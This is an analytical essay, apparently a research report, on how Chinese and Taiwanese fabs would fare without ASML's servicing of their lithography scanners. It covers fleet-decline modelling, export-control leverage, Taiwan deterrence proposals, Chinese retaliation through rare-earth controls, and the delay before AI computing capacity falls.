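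Supplies of second-hand parts from other countries are less reliable. American and allied officials would try to stop the trade, and the owners of working scanners elsewhere have little reason to sell them while demand for chips is high. In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce expects Chinese fabs to consider both stockpiling and third-party maintenance, but warns that the precision components in high-end equipment limit what these measures can achieve.

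### Chinese lasers and scanners

The light source is the major scanner part that China seems closest to replacing. Beijing RSLaser might replace Cymer and Gigaphoton as the supplier, but ChinaTalk doesn't give an example of an ASML immersion scanner running on an RSLaser light source. A fab would probably need months to adapt and qualify the first laser, though the same solution could then work on many NXT:1980i machines.

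China started series production of its own immersion DUV scanners in July 2026, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by 中央社's *路透：中國開始量產自主研發浸潤式DUV微影機* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* names Aishengna as the maker, while 快科技 names Shanghai Micro Electronics, an older toolmaker. TrendForce reported in 2025 that SMIC was testing a machine from a third company, Yuliangsheng.

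SMIC's test machine was designed for 28 nm chips, but TrendForce, again citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company was using it with multiple patterning to make 7 nm-class chips. In theory, the machine could reach 5 nm with much lower yields. A machine under test can print a few good wafers long before it can do so continuously. Multiple patterning also makes slow or unreliable scanners more expensive to use, because each wafer needs extra passes.

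Tom's Hardware's roadmap article forecasts about five Chinese immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. At 20 a year, replacing 343 scanners would take about 17 years, although production would presumably speed up.

Longer-term forecasts differ by years. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. The project itself expects immersion DUV later, in the mid-2030s. That forecast can be consistent with production starting in 2026 if the first machines use foreign parts or perform too poorly to count.

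@lithos_graphein considers even 2030 too early. The engineer mainly cites Nikon, which builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs. That comparison would be much weaker after a service ban. Advanced fabs outside China can reject Nikon's scanners because they can use ASML's, but a Chinese fab with failing scanners might have to accept whatever it could get and help the manufacturer improve it. The engineer's own argument against the ban depends on a similar change.

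Chinese toolmakers could help sooner by repairing ASML's machines than by building replacements. A company that designs wafer stages and immersion hoods already has staff who understand how these components fail and suppliers who can make precision parts. Aishengna might therefore keep dozens of ASML scanners running in the time it takes to build 20 of its own.

### A simple model of the fleet

A short calculation shows how much depends on local repairs. Suppose a scanner runs for L months, on average, before it has a failure that would normally need outside help. Local engineers can fix a share r of these failures, and the rest stop the machine for good. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the share of machines still running after t months is:

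share running = exp(−(1 − r) × t / L)

This formula is like the one in the example of EUV machines in Taiwan, except that it shows local repairs separately. The table gives the share still running after one year. All the inputs are illustrative because no public measurements of L or r exist.

| Mean time to a failure needing outside help (L) | None fixed locally (r = 0) | Half fixed (r = 0.5) | 80% fixed (r = 0.8) | 95% fixed (r = 0.95) |
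|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 37% | 67% | 90% |
| 12 months | 37% | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| 24 months | 61% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

With L at 12 months, a fleet of 343 machines would shrink to about 126 after a year if local engineers could fix none of these failures, and to about 281 if they could fix 80%. Half the machines would be out of action after about eight months in the first case and about three and a half years in the second.

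The forecasts differ mainly over r. For almost all the machines to have stopped after a year, failures would have to be frequent and local repairs almost nonexistent. Fouquet's forecast holds only if r is close to 1. If L is 12 months, local engineers would have to fix about 90% of the difficult failures to keep 90% of the machines running for a year. The Arizona engineer's estimate of 95% can't be used for r because it includes easy problems.

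The model leaves out several things that would help the fabs, including stocks of spare parts. Enough parts to fix every failure for the first six months would delay the decline by six months. With L at 12 months and r at 0, 61% of the machines would then still be running after a year, instead of 37%.

Stripping broken scanners for parts could help even more. If each one supplied parts for three later repairs, the fleet would lose only one scanner for every four otherwise unfixable failures, and 78% of the scanners would still be running after a year. This assumes that different parts fail in different machines, which becomes less likely as the fleet ages.

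Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It counts a machine as running even if it prints badly. If 82% of the machines still ran but each produced 10% fewer good wafers, output would fall to 74% of its original level. Many machines may also fail at around the same time, for example if they are the same age and need the same part. And r would change over time, rising as engineers learned and falling as they used up their spare parts.

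New Chinese scanners would make up for few of the early losses. With no local repairs, the fleet loses about 217 machines in the first year, and 20 Chinese ones would replace fewer than a tenth of them. With 80% of failures fixed locally, the fleet loses about 62, and the same 20 would replace almost a third.

For the immersion fleet, a gradual decline over one to several years fits the evidence better than a halt within months or continued normal operation. Trained engineers, large stocks and a fleet dominated by one model make it unlikely that r would be near 0 in the first year. But r seems equally unlikely to stay near 1 for long without ASML's software or new Zeiss lenses.

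Production of advanced chips might suffer while the machines are still running. Even an NXT:1980i that is working properly is specified to align layers from different machines only to within 2.5 nm, according to WinFuture, which leaves little room for drift.

However, China could reserve its best scanners for advanced chips and let production of older chips fall. AEI estimates that the 90 or so machines bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI accelerators it reportedly shipped in 2025. Even in the bad case, 126 machines would be left, more than the 90 or so in that estimate. The estimate starts from a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposure passes per machine per year, which no real scanner achieves, and moving scanners between fabs without ASML would be risky. Still, a shrinking fleet could hurt Chinese makers of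 car and appliance chips well before it stopped Huawei's production.

### EUV machines without ASML

China's chances of running EUV machines without ASML are much worse. According to Tom's Hardware's roadmap article, the Chinese EUV prototype reported in December 2025 has not made any chips, and no primary source ever confirmed earlier Chinese media reports that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026.

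The EUV prototype would not help fabs keep their immersion scanners running, because its light source and optics are too different. AI Futures Project forecasts commercial-scale Chinese EUV in the late 2030s. Patel expected pre-commercial tools by 2030, a much lower standard.

Obtaining a complete ASML EUV machine would be a shortcut for China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had confronted ASML with its suspicion that China had one (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). ASML categorically denied shipping any EUV system to China, or any component specifically designed for one (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (TechSpot, 2026) summarised the company's answer as "that's impossible".

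As Liu reports it, ASML's denial covers its own shipments, so it would not rule out a customer or dealer diverting a machine that ASML had delivered elsewhere. But an EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes, and few companies own one. ASML would probably notice if it lost contact with a machine it normally monitors and supplies with parts. For these reasons, some industry observers ridiculed the American concern.

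A month later, *In the chip war export bans have worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) said that no EUV machine had been exported to China since 2019. Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter controls and would have had good reason to publicise a leak, so their statement carries some weight, though they may not have known what prompted the government's suspicion. The suspicion is probably wrong, because there is no public evidence of a machine in China and the company that tracks the machines has firmly denied it.

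If a machine did arrive, the owner would first have to reassemble it, restore the vacuum, align the mirrors and start the tin-plasma light source. ASML's specialists normally do this work. Former ASML employees might manage some of it and perhaps get the machine to print test patterns.

Regular production would be far harder. The light source would keep needing new parts, and the owner would have no second machine to take them from. In the Taiwan example, a machine developed an unfixable fault every ten weeks on average. At that rate, the machine would have less than a 1% chance of still running after a year. The real fault rate is unknown, but engineers without EUV production experience would probably do worse than those in Taiwan.

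The machine would probably be more useful to China as a source of components to study, which Gilli and colleagues also see as a benefit of having one.

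## What leverage the dependence gives, and to whom

Without ASML's support, Chinese fabs would probably decline over one to several years, and EUV machines in Taiwan would probably fail sooner. This dependence gives leverage over both to whoever controls that support, but so far the leverage is mostly unused. Using it to change what China does would take more than letting machines wear out.

### When dependence becomes leverage

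*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, which some states can exploit. They wrote that a state needs effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) quotes their account of what such a state can do, which includes gathering information and choking off flows. Servicing allows both, because an engineer who maintains a scanner learns something about how its owner uses it and can stop maintaining it.

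For withheld service to change a target's behaviour, four things must be true:

- The holder can withhold the service, and nobody else can replace it.
- The harm arrives before the target adapts.
- The holder can bear its own losses and the target's retaliation.
- The target believes that complying will bring the service back.

A threat must come with a believable promise to spare the target if it complies. Pauly (2025) writes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that a threat works only if the punishment depends on what the target does. He adds that steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise of relief less convincing. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, similarly draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to argue that a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply and may do what the threat was meant to prevent.

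A government that only wants to weaken the target doesn't need to promise it anything. If Washington wants SMIC to make fewer chips, withdrawing service works to the extent that the scanners fail, whatever Beijing believes. Such a government should act early and give little warning. A government that wants a concession has to state its demand and then hold off while the target decides.

### Three cases

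The answers in the table are judgements based on the evidence about wear, stockpiles and export rules.

| Condition | EUV machines in Taiwan under attack | Immersion DUV machines in Chinese fabs | Samsung and SK Hynix fabs in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder withhold service? | Yes, and a war might do it anyway | Yes, but Chinese firms could replace some of it | Yes, through US licences |
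| Would harm come before the target adapts? | Probably | Partly | Probably |
| Could the holder bear the cost? | Yes after an invasion, but a false alarm would be very expensive | Probably, unless China retaliates widely | Yes, though memory buyers would suffer |
| Would the target expect relief for complying? | Doubtful | No, under current US policy | Mostly |

An occupier of Taiwan would have no second source of EUV parts and no Chinese engineers with production experience. Refusing to help it would do the allies little extra harm, because an invasion would probably have stopped TSMC's exports already. The leverage is weakest in the reward it offers Beijing for leaving Taiwan alone, which is continued access to the chips made there. American controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies, so Beijing has less to lose by invading. Washington has eased some of those controls,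 and Chow gives the example of the H200, which Nvidia may now sell to China. TSMC makes that chip, so each sale gives China a small reason to want the Taiwanese fabs running.

In China, the harm would come slowly enough for fabs to adapt to some of it. Zhang reports that Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects domestic lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, Chinese replacements would start to matter while many of ASML's scanners were still working.

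ASML could survive the loss of its Chinese business. It made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). China's share of about 20% would be roughly €2.3 billion of that quarter's sales, so even if ASML had lost all its Chinese sales and saved nothing on costs, it would still have made about €2.7 billion.

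But China has been offered nothing in return for complying. The MATCH Act sets out how allies can get American controls lifted but makes China no comparable offer. By Pauly's standard, the bill is reasonably designed to coerce The Hague and Tokyo. It would weaken China without giving it a reason to behave differently.

Washington's leverage is strongest over Samsung and SK Hynix. They need American tools in South Korea as well as in China, so they could hardly turn to smuggled parts, and past renewals give them reason to expect that their licences will be renewed if they cooperate. Strong leverage can still harm the country that holds it. New York, for example, may have lost two fabs because of the Dalian dispute.

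### Who controls the decision

ASML has the engineers, the parts and whatever remote access exists, but it has the least interest in using them against a customer. At the Semafor event in November, Fouquet described export control as a balance between supplying a technology too quickly and refusing it altogether. According to Guancha, he said that complete refusal disappoints customers and makes them develop their own technology. ASML sells to chipmakers in many countries, and all of them would notice if it stopped one customer's machines. It would probably do so only under a government order or after an invasion had begun.

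The Dutch government can stop the servicing work by refusing licences, but it wants to make that decision itself. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", Quell reports. If the MATCH Act passes, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce the act, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. In Washington, Sjoerdsma told reporters that both countries want to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, according to Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

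The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, is a possible countermeasure to American pressure, but it has a poor record. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, and many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML also needs American components, so it would find it even harder to defy the US government.

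Those components give the United States the final say over ASML in a long dispute. AEI wants servicing to end, but it would have the United States use its control over Dutch machines only after diplomacy fails. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align its allies' export controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". The United States has the legal tools that Farrell and Newman's theory requires, but Congress and the White House disagree about using them, which makes American threats and promises harder to believe.

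TSMC owns the machines in Taiwan, and its staff could stop them without a network connection or a foreign government's permission. It would also lose the most if they stopped, so it has an interest in an invader expecting the fabs to be useless, but not in actually having to disable them.

In an invasion, ASML, TSMC and perhaps two governments might have only hours to agree on a remote stop. McKinney and Harris, two American scholars of strategy, wrote in 2021 that a Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one anonymous analyst's account, and a real invasion could take far longer. The Hague and Washington would have much more influence over withdrawing parts and engineers, because that could wait until the outcome was clear.

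### Whether worthless fabs would deter an invasion

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) doubted that the United States could still defeat an invasion of Taiwan, and proposed deterring one by making conquest too damaging to China. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs, perhaps with a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. Its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers, and the United States would prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. As a precedent, they cite Sweden's threat to destroy its iron ore mines, which was meant to deter Nazi Germany.

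The plan combined the destruction of the fabs with guerrilla resistance, missiles aimed at SMIC's fab in Shanghai, and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris thought that no single punishment would be enough. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that the United States had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

In simplified form, China would have reason to attack if:

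U + F − C > S

U is the value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan, F is what the fabs add to or subtract from that value, C is everything else Beijing would lose in the war, and S is the value of leaving things as they are. F is positive if the fabs are working but can be negative if they are idle, because China would lose the chips it now buys from them. The threat to TSMC lowers F, sanctions raise C, and reassurance raises S.

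Critics can object that U is so large that F hardly matters. Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its motives include nationalism and the Communist Party's legitimacy. McKinney and Harris reply that China has long tolerated the current situation and that a ruinous war would wreck its other goals, such as modernisation by 2035. They recall that Mao told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back at that time. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders consider costs, but it does not show that chips matter much to them. In a later article, *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), McKinney and Harris described China's past restraint as overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough reasons not to attack. The state of the fabs would matter most if the other reasons had weakened and the decision was close.

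The plan would also hurt the country it is meant to protect. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and favors an embargo on chip sales to China instead. An embargo would leave the fabs standing and spare the rest of the world a severe chip shortage. McKinney and Harris accept that destroying the fabs would do great harm, but argue that a war between great powers would do far more. That comparison supports the plan only if the threat prevents an invasion, because if it failed, Taiwan would suffer both the invasion and the loss of its main industry.

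Beijing might not believe a threat to destroy the fabs. Once Taiwan had lost, carrying it out would do nothing for the people who worked there, so Taiwan's leaders would have good reason to leave the fabs intact. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem but could go off by mistake. McKinney and Harris themselves call credibility "a major challenge", and Taiwanese officials publicly rejected such ideas in 2022.

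The fabs' dependence on foreign service avoids part of this problem. Nobody in Taiwan would have to destroy anything, because a war would interrupt deliveries and ASML would presumably stop helping an occupier. China should find that easier to believe than a promise of self-destruction. But the loss of service would take effect more slowly, and TSMC's immersion scanners might keep printing older chips for some time.

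Beijing might also doubt that the refusal of service would last. After six months without TSMC's chips, carmakers, phone companies and AI developers would want the fabs running again, whoever controlled them. An occupier could offer to resume exports if ASML's engineers returned. A remote kill switch would not solve this, since ASML could presumably reverse it. The deterrent therefore depends less on the switch than on whether the Netherlands and the United States would keep refusing service through a long shortage. China can already expect the EUV machines to fail without service, so the switch would only prevent the weeks or months of production before they did.

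### Cutting service in China, threatening to cut it, or continuing it

AEI argues for cutting service now because most of the 800,000 AI accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used chips from a stockpile that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. As that stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend more on SMIC's scanners. It aims to have 1.6 million logic dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) in 2026. AEI puts China's current output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. A cut-off would therefore come as the scanners in China became more important, and before Chinese toolmakers could replace them.

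The main drawback of withdrawing service is that the allies can do it only once. Afterwards, ASML would have no engineers in the fabs and no service to withdraw in a later crisis. Part of AEI's concern is that the fleet is growing, and the allies could stop that growth by refusing to supply new scanners while still maintaining the old ones.

Threatening to end servicing would keep the option open. The Netherlands and the United States could, for example, promise to continue servicing existing scanners as long as China did not attack or blockade Taiwan. That would give Beijing a clear condition and something to lose. But the scanners would take a year or more to decline after servicing stopped, so Chinese leaders might expect to win a war well before the effect became serious. They would also have reason to stockpile parts in the meantime. And the threat would work only if they believed the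 promise, even as members of Congress were trying to end servicing altogether.

Smaller demands suit the threat better. A government might withhold one kind of replacement module until China released a particular shipment of minerals, then supply it. Both sides could check that the other had kept the bargain, and neither would have to trust a promise lasting decades.

Continuing the service is useful in itself because, as Fouquet pointed out, ASML learns what condition the machines are in. Its engineers can presumably tell where a scanner is, how often it runs and whether someone has modified it. Outside analysts have to estimate even the number of scanners in China from incomplete sales figures.

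The knowledge belongs to ASML, though, and governments might get little of it. A Chinese fab that suspected ASML's engineers of reporting to Washington would restrict what they saw. It might work better if China agreed to share maintenance records openly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips, which could help verify an international agreement, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The paper warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make such rules harder to apply. Shared maintenance records could help verify limits on chip production sooner, because service visits already happen.

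A compromise would follow the distinction Estevez drew in 2024, continuing routine maintenance but refusing key components. It would also refuse upgrades. ASML would keep some of its knowledge of the machines. This is probably better for anyone who wants influence over China into the 2030s. The case for a complete cut-off is stronger for someone who thinks the next few years will decide the competition in AI. @lithos_graphein attributes the urgency in Washington partly to a belief that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) is close.

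### How China could retaliate

China also has leverage over foreign manufacturers, and has used it. In April 2025, it retaliated against new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Within about two months, shortages had stopped production at some car factories abroad. China announced much broader controls in October. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, it agreed to suspend those controls for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

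Yttrium was among the seven metals. Its oxide protects the inside of etching chambers, so a long interruption in supply could make tools in foreign fabs harder to maintain. Other countries can refine yttrium and apply the coatings, but much of their raw material comes from China.

The Nexperia dispute shows how fast such pressure can work. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged around 70% of its chips. The chips are cheap, but carmakers had no quick replacement, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow exports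 again.

China met all four conditions for leverage in the Nexperia case. It controlled the factories, the harm came within weeks, its own losses were bearable, and the Dutch government could see what would bring the chips back. A ban on servicing scanners would hurt China far more slowly than the Nexperia export ban hurt Honda.

A more recent case involves one of ASML's suppliers. On 24 July 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses, to 14 European organisations, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). The ban also forbids foreigners to pass on such goods if they come from China. One of the 14 was Sindlhauser Materials, a small German precision-coatings firm that Nieuws.nl's *EU onderhandelt met China over ASML-toeleverancier* (2026) calls an important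 supplier to ASML.

Sindlhauser got almost all its rare earths from China and could close within months, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Guancha. The German and Bavarian governments have helped it look for other suppliers and recycle material. The EU has discussed an exchange in which it would lift restrictions on one Chinese company and China would then lift those on Sindlhauser. All EU member states would have to agree. The two sides have also agreed to warn each other of future export restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

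China was responding to European sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, not to chip controls, but the case is still a warning about those controls because of how Beijing may have found the company. Foreign firms applying for a Chinese rare earth licence have to name their customers, explain how they will use the material and provide photographs of the finished product. Officials told Bloomberg that China had used such information to map supply chains, while the German government had nothing comparable. China has thus gained both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, and could look for other small companies that ASML depends on.

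There is no sign yet that the Sindlhauser ban has reduced ASML's output. China also has a reason to be careful, since damage to ASML could delay the machines and parts that Chinese fabs still buy. A complete ban on sales and service would remove that reason. The Dutch government would have to plan for more pressure on ASML's suppliers after such a ban, and for pressure on Dutch industries unrelated to chips.

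### The delay before AI computing power falls

Even a successful cut-off would affect only future chips. Processors already in data centres need electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, but no servicing from ASML, so their owners could continue to train and run AI models on them for years.

New processors would also keep arriving for a while. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days in the fab per lithography layer, so a 7 nm chip with 80 lithography steps would take about 11 to 17 weeks. The other figures below are rough estimates for an AI server, and queues at any stage could add to them.

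| Stage | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the wafer | 11 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Testing the chips and packaging them with memory | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Building and testing the server | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Shipping and installation | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total | 21 weeks | 41 weeks |

A wafer that starts today would become a working server in about five to nine months. If every scanner in a fab stopped tonight, the fab could still finish wafers that had already had their last exposure, so new servers would keep appearing for roughly 10 to 24 weeks. If the scanners deteriorated gradually, as those in China probably would, the shortage would take longer to appear and would be smaller at first.

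A stockpile of finished chips adds to the delay, as Huawei's store of TSMC chips did in 2025.

Suppose a country has 1 million AI processors running and adds 800,000 a year. A cut-off halves its production of new processors, but only after eight months. At the end of the first year it would have about 1.67 million processors instead of 1.8 million, a loss of 7%. After three years it would have about 2.47 million instead of 3.4 million, a loss of 27%. The example ignores growth in production, which would make the loss larger, and the retirement of old processors. Better algorithms could offset some of the loss, and Ansari counts them among the main threats to any policy that governs AI through computing power.

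A service ban would take about a year or two to have much effect, so it would offer little to someone who expects decisive advances in AI within that time. It makes more sense as a way to limit how many processors China has around 2029 or 2030, when its own scanners may have begun to replace ASML's.

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the same delay would apply to the United States and its allies, which depend on TSMC for nearly all their AI processors. After several months, their data centres could grow only as fast as fabs elsewhere could supply processors. They would stay ahead of China at first because they would start with many more processors, but SMIC would still be making chips, and China would slowly catch up. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative strength in AI might therefore see some benefit in an idle TSMC, which is a serious problem for the idea that worthless fabs would protect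 Taiwan.
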